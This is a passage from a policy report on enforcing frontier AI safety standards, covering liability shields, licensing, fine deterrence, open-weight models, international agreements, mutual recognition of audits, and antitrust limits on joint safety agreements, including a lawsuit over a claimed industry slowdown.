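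The third way is to shield companies that meet the standard from some lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability when its model causes at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, as long as the developer didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. One way to satisfy the bill would be to write a similar protocol and sign an agreement letting a federal agency test the developer's models, though the models wouldn't have to pass.

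The objection to a liability shield is that it removes a company's reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a control that the standard doesn't require costs $20 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The control would reduce expected damages by $50 million, so a company that has to pay for its accidents should buy it, but a fully shielded company would save nothing by doing so.

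Supporters can reply that a liability shield gives companies a reason to adopt a voluntary standard, and that after a disaster a jury may judge even a sensible precaution harshly. A narrow shield would answer most of the objection. It could protect a company only from punitive damages, which a court adds as punishment, so victims would still recover their losses. The company could also lose the protection if it failed to fix a critical audit finding by the deadline.

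The last and strongest way to enforce the standard is licensing, under which a company may not sell a model, or perhaps use it widely in house, without a certificate. Hassabis's proposal would eventually work like this. New York and Illinois already require large developers to register, but this is closer to keeping a list of companies than to licensing them. Developers mainly have to give their names, addresses and owners, and a company that doesn't file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

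Opponents of licensing fear delay and political favouritism, and expect large companies to handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models supports the fear of favouritism, because the government stopped sales without first publishing a test that the company could pass. Supporters can propose published criteria, a 30-day deadline, a right of appeal to a court, and a threshold high enough to exempt most developers. Those measures would help, but an agency under pressure could still delay a decision by repeatedly asking for more information.

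Presumed compliance looks like the best place to start, since several laws already allow for it and a mistake is fairly easy to reverse. Licensing makes more sense for models like Astra, which can break into well-defended systems without guidance, because a fine after release can't undo the harm.

### Whether the fines are large enough

In the earlier game, Alder gained $200 million a year by skipping the standard while its rival complied. The expected fine has to be larger than that to deter Alder. The table assumes that Alder has $50 billion in revenue, that regulators have a 20% chance of catching a violation, and that they impose the highest penalty when they catch one.

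| Law or bill | Highest penalty | Expected cost to Alder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| Schatz and Warner's bill, one violation lasting a year | $91 million | $18 million |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 |
| Any of the three states, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 |

Only the EU's fine exceeds the gain. The expected state fine for a first violation is a thousandth of the gain, and Alder would pay only $1 million even if detection were certain. An earlier version of California's bill capped fines at $10 million, and New York's caps were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even a $30 million fine would have cost Alder only $6 million in expectation.

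A state could raise the total penalty by treating each failure as a separate violation, since the statutes don't specify how to count violations. If Alder committed in its framework to a hacking test every two weeks and missed all 26 in a year, New York could seek $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the others, or $76 million in all. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be about $15 million.

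The European figure is also uncertain. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and at a quarter of it the expected cost falls to $75 million. Nobody knows the real chance of detection either. The full fine would deter Alder if that chance were above 13% ($200 million divided by $1.5 billion). But some violations are worth far more. In the previous example, Alder earned an extra $1.2 billion by launching first instead of complying, and the Commission would need an 80% chance of catching it to cancel that gain.

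For a model that valuable, the power to stop sales may matter more than the fine. If a fifth of Alder's revenue comes from Europe, it earns about $27 million a day there, so a 60-day withdrawal would cost it $1.6 billion. A withdrawal can also start while the model is still dangerous, but a fine may arrive after years of appeals.

Better detection also helps. If an independent audit raised the chance of catching a violation from 20% to 60%, the expected European fine would rise to $900 million. Illinois requires such an audit but its fine is tiny, and the EU has few staff to find violations despite its large fine. A federal law could combine Illinois's audit with a penalty based on revenue.

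The state penalties are probably enough to get companies to file reports on time. A lawsuit by an attorney general would embarrass a company and alarm its customers, and people who suffer harm could use the evidence in their own cases.

### Foreign developers and downloadable models

A regulator can most easily punish a foreign company that has customers, staff or money in the regulator's territory. The EU could fine a Chinese developer that sells access to its model in Europe, or order it to stop selling there. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. But if a developer has no office or bank account there, the Attorney General might win in court and collect nothing.

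The standard is even harder to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A regulator can order the developer to take down its copy, but copies already downloaded will keep working, and users can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

The important check on these models has to come before publication. An auditor could test what a model can do with its refusals removed, since somebody will probably remove them within days of release. If the model crosses a threshold for serious harm, the developer could sell access through its own filtered service instead of publishing the model. This would deprive researchers and small businesses of a useful tool, so the threshold should be high and the test results public.

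A government that can't reach the developer could put duties on the businesses that distribute or run the model, such as websites that host weights and cloud companies that rent out computers. That would stop many ordinary users, but not a criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency with its own computers.

American accounting offers a hopeful precedent for inspections in China. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from properly inspecting audit firms there. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. Access to a valuable market may also persuade some AI developers to accept an audit. Agreement would be harder to reach, though, because China could see a frontier model as a military asset, and a developer that gives its model away has few sales to lose.

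### The Paris Declaration and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, nine national leaders and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral and Hugging Face, none of which had signed the White House accord. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX or any Chinese developer.

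The signatories promised to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use, and to comply with safety standards that national authorities write or recognise. The word "recognise" allows for a private standard with government approval.

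The declaration goes further than the accord because it calls for common standards, but it has no deadlines or penalties. Developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and their promise to shut models down covers only models they control, which excludes downloaded copies. The standard format may be the declaration's most practical early benefit, because it would let a regulator in Ottawa compare two companies' results without negotiating with either.

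On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could fill the largest gap in the Paris Declaration. It could also be much vaguer, since every member would have to accept the wording. A shared definition of a serious incident and a 72-hour deadline for reporting one would be a modest but useful result, because a model that escapes in one country can break into a computer in another within minutes.

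### Recognising each other's audits

Governments that agree on common requirements could also accept each other's audits. Otherwise, each may demand its own. If ten governments required separate audits of each of the six companies in the accord, with five frontier specialists on each team, the audits would take 300 specialists, which may be nearly everyone in the field.

Current American law makes it difficult to recognize foreign schemes. Illinois can accept an equivalent federal scheme in place of its own, but its act has no similar provision for a British or European one. The same auditor could probably reuse much of the evidence in a separate report for each government.

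Mutual recognition could also lower standards. If Britain, Japan and the EU accepted each other's certificates, companies would go to whichever country had the most lenient auditors. The three governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on how to accredit auditors and assigning them to companies. Each could repeat a random fifth of the tests behind a foreign certificate, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat. It could then stop accepting certificates from a country if the repeated tests often contradicted the original results.

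The countries would also have to decide how to handle secrets in audit reports. An American company may refuse to share its full report with the Japanese government, and the American government may forbid it if the report describes how to break into protected systems. The countries could exchange the signed conclusions and standard test results, and let a few officials with security clearances read the rest in the country where the audit took place.

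## Keeping safety agreements within competition law

A contract that penalized Alder and Elm financially for skipping the standard could raise each company's yearly profit from $500 million to $800 million. A competition lawyer would ask where the extra $300 million comes from. If customers buy more because they trust the products, the contract has probably helped them. But if customers pay the same for models that improve more slowly, because the companies no longer feel pressure to compete, Alder and Elm have formed a cartel, even if they meant well.

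### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate it. But an informal understanding can count as an agreement.

Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better products, and considering whether a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

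Under the rule of reason, a defendant can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In the 1970s an association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown by pointing to the dangers of racing would face the same objection. They would do better to argue that a common test helps customers compare products and so improves competition.

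Losing a case is expensive because private plaintiffs can collect three times their loss. Suppose four companies with 50 million paying subscribers between them agree to a three-month delay, and a court finds that it made each month's subscription worth $2 less. The subscribers' loss would be $300 million and the damages would be $900 million. The subscribers could collect the whole sum from any one of the four, and that company couldn't make the others contribute.

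Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, the European counterpart, also separates agreements that aim to restrict competition from those that only have that effect. It allows a restrictive agreement that improves products or technology, shares the benefit with consumers, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three could do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. An AI standard should therefore describe its requirements as a minimum and never discourage members from exceeding them.

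### Five joint acts, from safest to riskiest

| Joint act | Risk | Main reason | Safer version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a common test method | Low | Each company still decides what to build and when to sell it | Let anyone comment on the method and use it |
| Sharing incident data | Low, if the data concern only safety | Reports can reveal launch dates, customers or costs | Send reports through an independent body that removes commercial details |
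| Requiring an audit before release | Medium | It can hold back products and keep out newcomers | Offer audits to every developer on equal terms, with a deadline |
| Refusing to deal with non-compliant firms | High | It is a group boycott | Publish the audit results and let each firm decide alone |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Highest | It limits output | Let each company decide alone, or have a law require the delay |

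The competition-law risk of sharing incident data depends on which details a company shares. OpenAI can tell Google that agents escaped through a flaw in a package service. But if OpenAI adds that it will therefore postpone its new agent until March, Google learns that it won't have to compete with that agent before then.

A required audit is harder to judge. Suppose the approved auditors can handle four releases a month, and the largest companies have booked every place until the summer. Birch, the small company with clever training methods, would have to wait months to release a finished model. A court would probably be more sympathetic to the requirement if the standards body reserved places for newcomers and let members sell models without a certificate, although allowing uncertified sales would weaken the standard.

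In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a heater manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its product a seal of approval, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas to heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. If the big cloud companies agreed not to rent computers to developers without a certificate, they would be doing much the same thing, especially since some of them sell competing models. A cloud company that made this decision alone would face much less legal risk.

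A joint delay looks most like a classic cartel, since the companies agree to supply less. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that even a coordinated limit on early access to dangerous models could be illegal per se.

### How a standards body becomes liable

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a safety code for boilers, which most states had adopted into law by the time of *Hydrolevel* (1982). The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler runs low on water. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a small company, Hydrolevel, began to win customers with a version that included a time delay.

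A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee on the subject. He and the subcommittee's chairman planned a letter asking the society about time delays. The society's staff passed it to the chairman, who drafted the reply without consulting the full subcommittee. The reply implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers.

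The Supreme Court held the society liable, although the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The volunteers appeared to speak for the society, and the Court reasoned that liability would give such bodies a reason to supervise their volunteers. A standards body could face the same liability if an Alder engineer, answering on its letterhead, wrote that Birch's monitoring method did not meet the one-hour rule.

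In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes manipulated a vote of the National Fire Protection Association, which was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, at a cost of over $100,000, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them. A plastic pipe maker sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, before the tripling that antitrust law requires.

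The largest steel pipe maker argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects, because so many governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed. AI companies should therefore not assume that they have a lobbyist's protection while they write a standard, even if a state plans to adopt it. (Asking the state itself for a rule is still protected.)

These cases suggest some procedures for an AI standards body:

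- At least three people, none of them from a competitor of the company affected, approve every official interpretation.
- The body publishes each question with the name and employer of whoever asked it.
- New members wait six months before voting, and each company and its affiliates share one vote.
- Every refusal of a certificate gives technical reasons, and the applicant can appeal to people who had no part in the decision.

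These rules don't guarantee immunity, but they would have made both schemes much harder to carry out. They also overlap with the defences against capture, so a body that adopts them for legal reasons may produce a better standard too.

### The 2004 Act

Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a body's standards work, including its use of a standard to test and certify products, by the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, it owes only the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of three times as much, if it loses an antitrust suit over that work.

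To qualify, a body must write voluntary consensus standards through an open process that balances different interests and includes due process and appeals. The planned Standards Authority might fail this test if its three founders controlled the votes.

The Act can limit a standards body's liability to single damages, but it does not protect the companies that take part. Under it, the engineering society in *Hydrolevel* could have owed single damages while McDonnell & Miller still owed triple. The Act also does not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market, and an agreement to hold back models until autumn is unlikely to count as standards work. A qualifying body can still lose in court and have to change its rules.

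### The lawsuit over the September slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, in federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

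The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes a subscription worth less. They treat Amodei's essay as the main proposal and the other leaders' public replies that day as acceptance, though they trace the coordination back to a joint statement by AI employees in July (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

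The plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". This gives them an unusually good record of what the executives said, but the companies can answer that publicly agreeing with an essay is different from committing to act on it. Since *Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. They would also have to show that the models improved more slowly as a result, which seems harder to prove than the public statements.

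The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven. Amodei said that some talks would need a waiver, and the complaint uses that remark as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. This may already make company lawyers more cautious.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their talks by issuing a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which officials wouldn't have to join. Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. It was already discussing the Standards Authority with Anthropic and Google.

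Both positions make sense for some kinds of cooperation. Altman is right that companies can develop a test method or warn each other about an escape without new legislation. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument over a waiver. But Amodei wanted to coordinate the pace of development, which is much closer to limiting output.

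Some evidence suggests that legal worries already hold back useful work. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit such testing of unreleased models. However, companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from competitors, which a waiver wouldn't remove.

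The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was much more suspicious of the request. Speaking personally, he said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The regulations could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

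*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects answers from a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and doubted that agencies have the authority or expertise to accept less competition in exchange for safety. At least one was open to an exemption, and another preferred direct regulation of AI because the companies' incentives had already proved inadequate. The Chamber doesn't give the number of experts, so the answers are more useful as arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

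### Four remedies

| Remedy | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from private lawsuits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency guidance | Good in practice | None | An agency can withdraw it |
| Review letter | Good for the plan described | None | Often takes months |
| Statutory exemption | Strong within its limits | Strong within its limits | May shelter a cartel |
| Government-convened process | Depends on the law behind it | Depends on the law behind it | Officials may favour some companies |

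Antitrust guidance has partly worked before. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about hacking. Companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 they began asking what new guidance should cover, according to ProMarket.

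In a review letter, the Justice Department tells one group whether it currently intends to sue over one plan. The FTC has a similar procedure. A review that takes months is too slow if a model is escaping now, but the agencies can work faster. In 2020 they promised to aim for answers within seven days on pandemic projects that concerned public health and safety. A similar promise for AI would be a small burden. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) finds that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver, although the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

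A statute could block suits like the one subscribers brought in *Buist*, which neither guidance nor a letter would have stopped. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July that would do this for some safety agreements. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers risks such as help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI that its developers can no longer control. It would let companies share information about these risks and agree to delay a model if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action served other purposes.

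Just Security's analysis, written by contributors to the bill, argues that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely. That seems too confident. Suppose Alder and three rivals have each built a better model that would cost $500 million more to run, and competition would force them to offer it at the old price. They identify a real hacking risk and agree to hold the models back for six months. The delay reduces the risk and saves them money, so a judge would have to decide afterwards how much the savings mattered.

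Under the bill, companies don't have to wait for an answer to their notice, delays have no time limit, and the public can't see the notice. The bill explicitly rules out price-fixing and boycotts in its provisions on sharing information, but not in those on delays. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a delay that failed the bill's tests or would probably increase overall risk. Congress could reduce the danger of a cartel by adding a 14-day waiting period and a 90-day limit on delays, and by requiring each notice to be published with sensitive details removed.

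Companies can't count on an exemption lasting, either. The protections for sharing information about hacking depend on a stopgap that expires on 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The government could instead convene the companies itself, but an official's presence doesn't make an agreement legal. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up prices. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval wouldn't have given them immunity. The president's signature on the September accord therefore doesn't protect whatever the six companies agree to at their regular meetings.

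The Defense Production Act lets the government bring competitors together for a national defence purpose, supervise their meetings and approve a voluntary agreement that gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this process in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The president would have to find a threat to national defence before using it for AI. That finding might be possible for a model that can break into military systems but is harder to justify for routine audits.

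Guidance and faster review letters are probably enough for common tests, incident reports and most auditing. A joint delay needs a firmer legal basis. The simplest is a law that requires every developer to pass an audit before release, because a company that delays a release because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its competitors.
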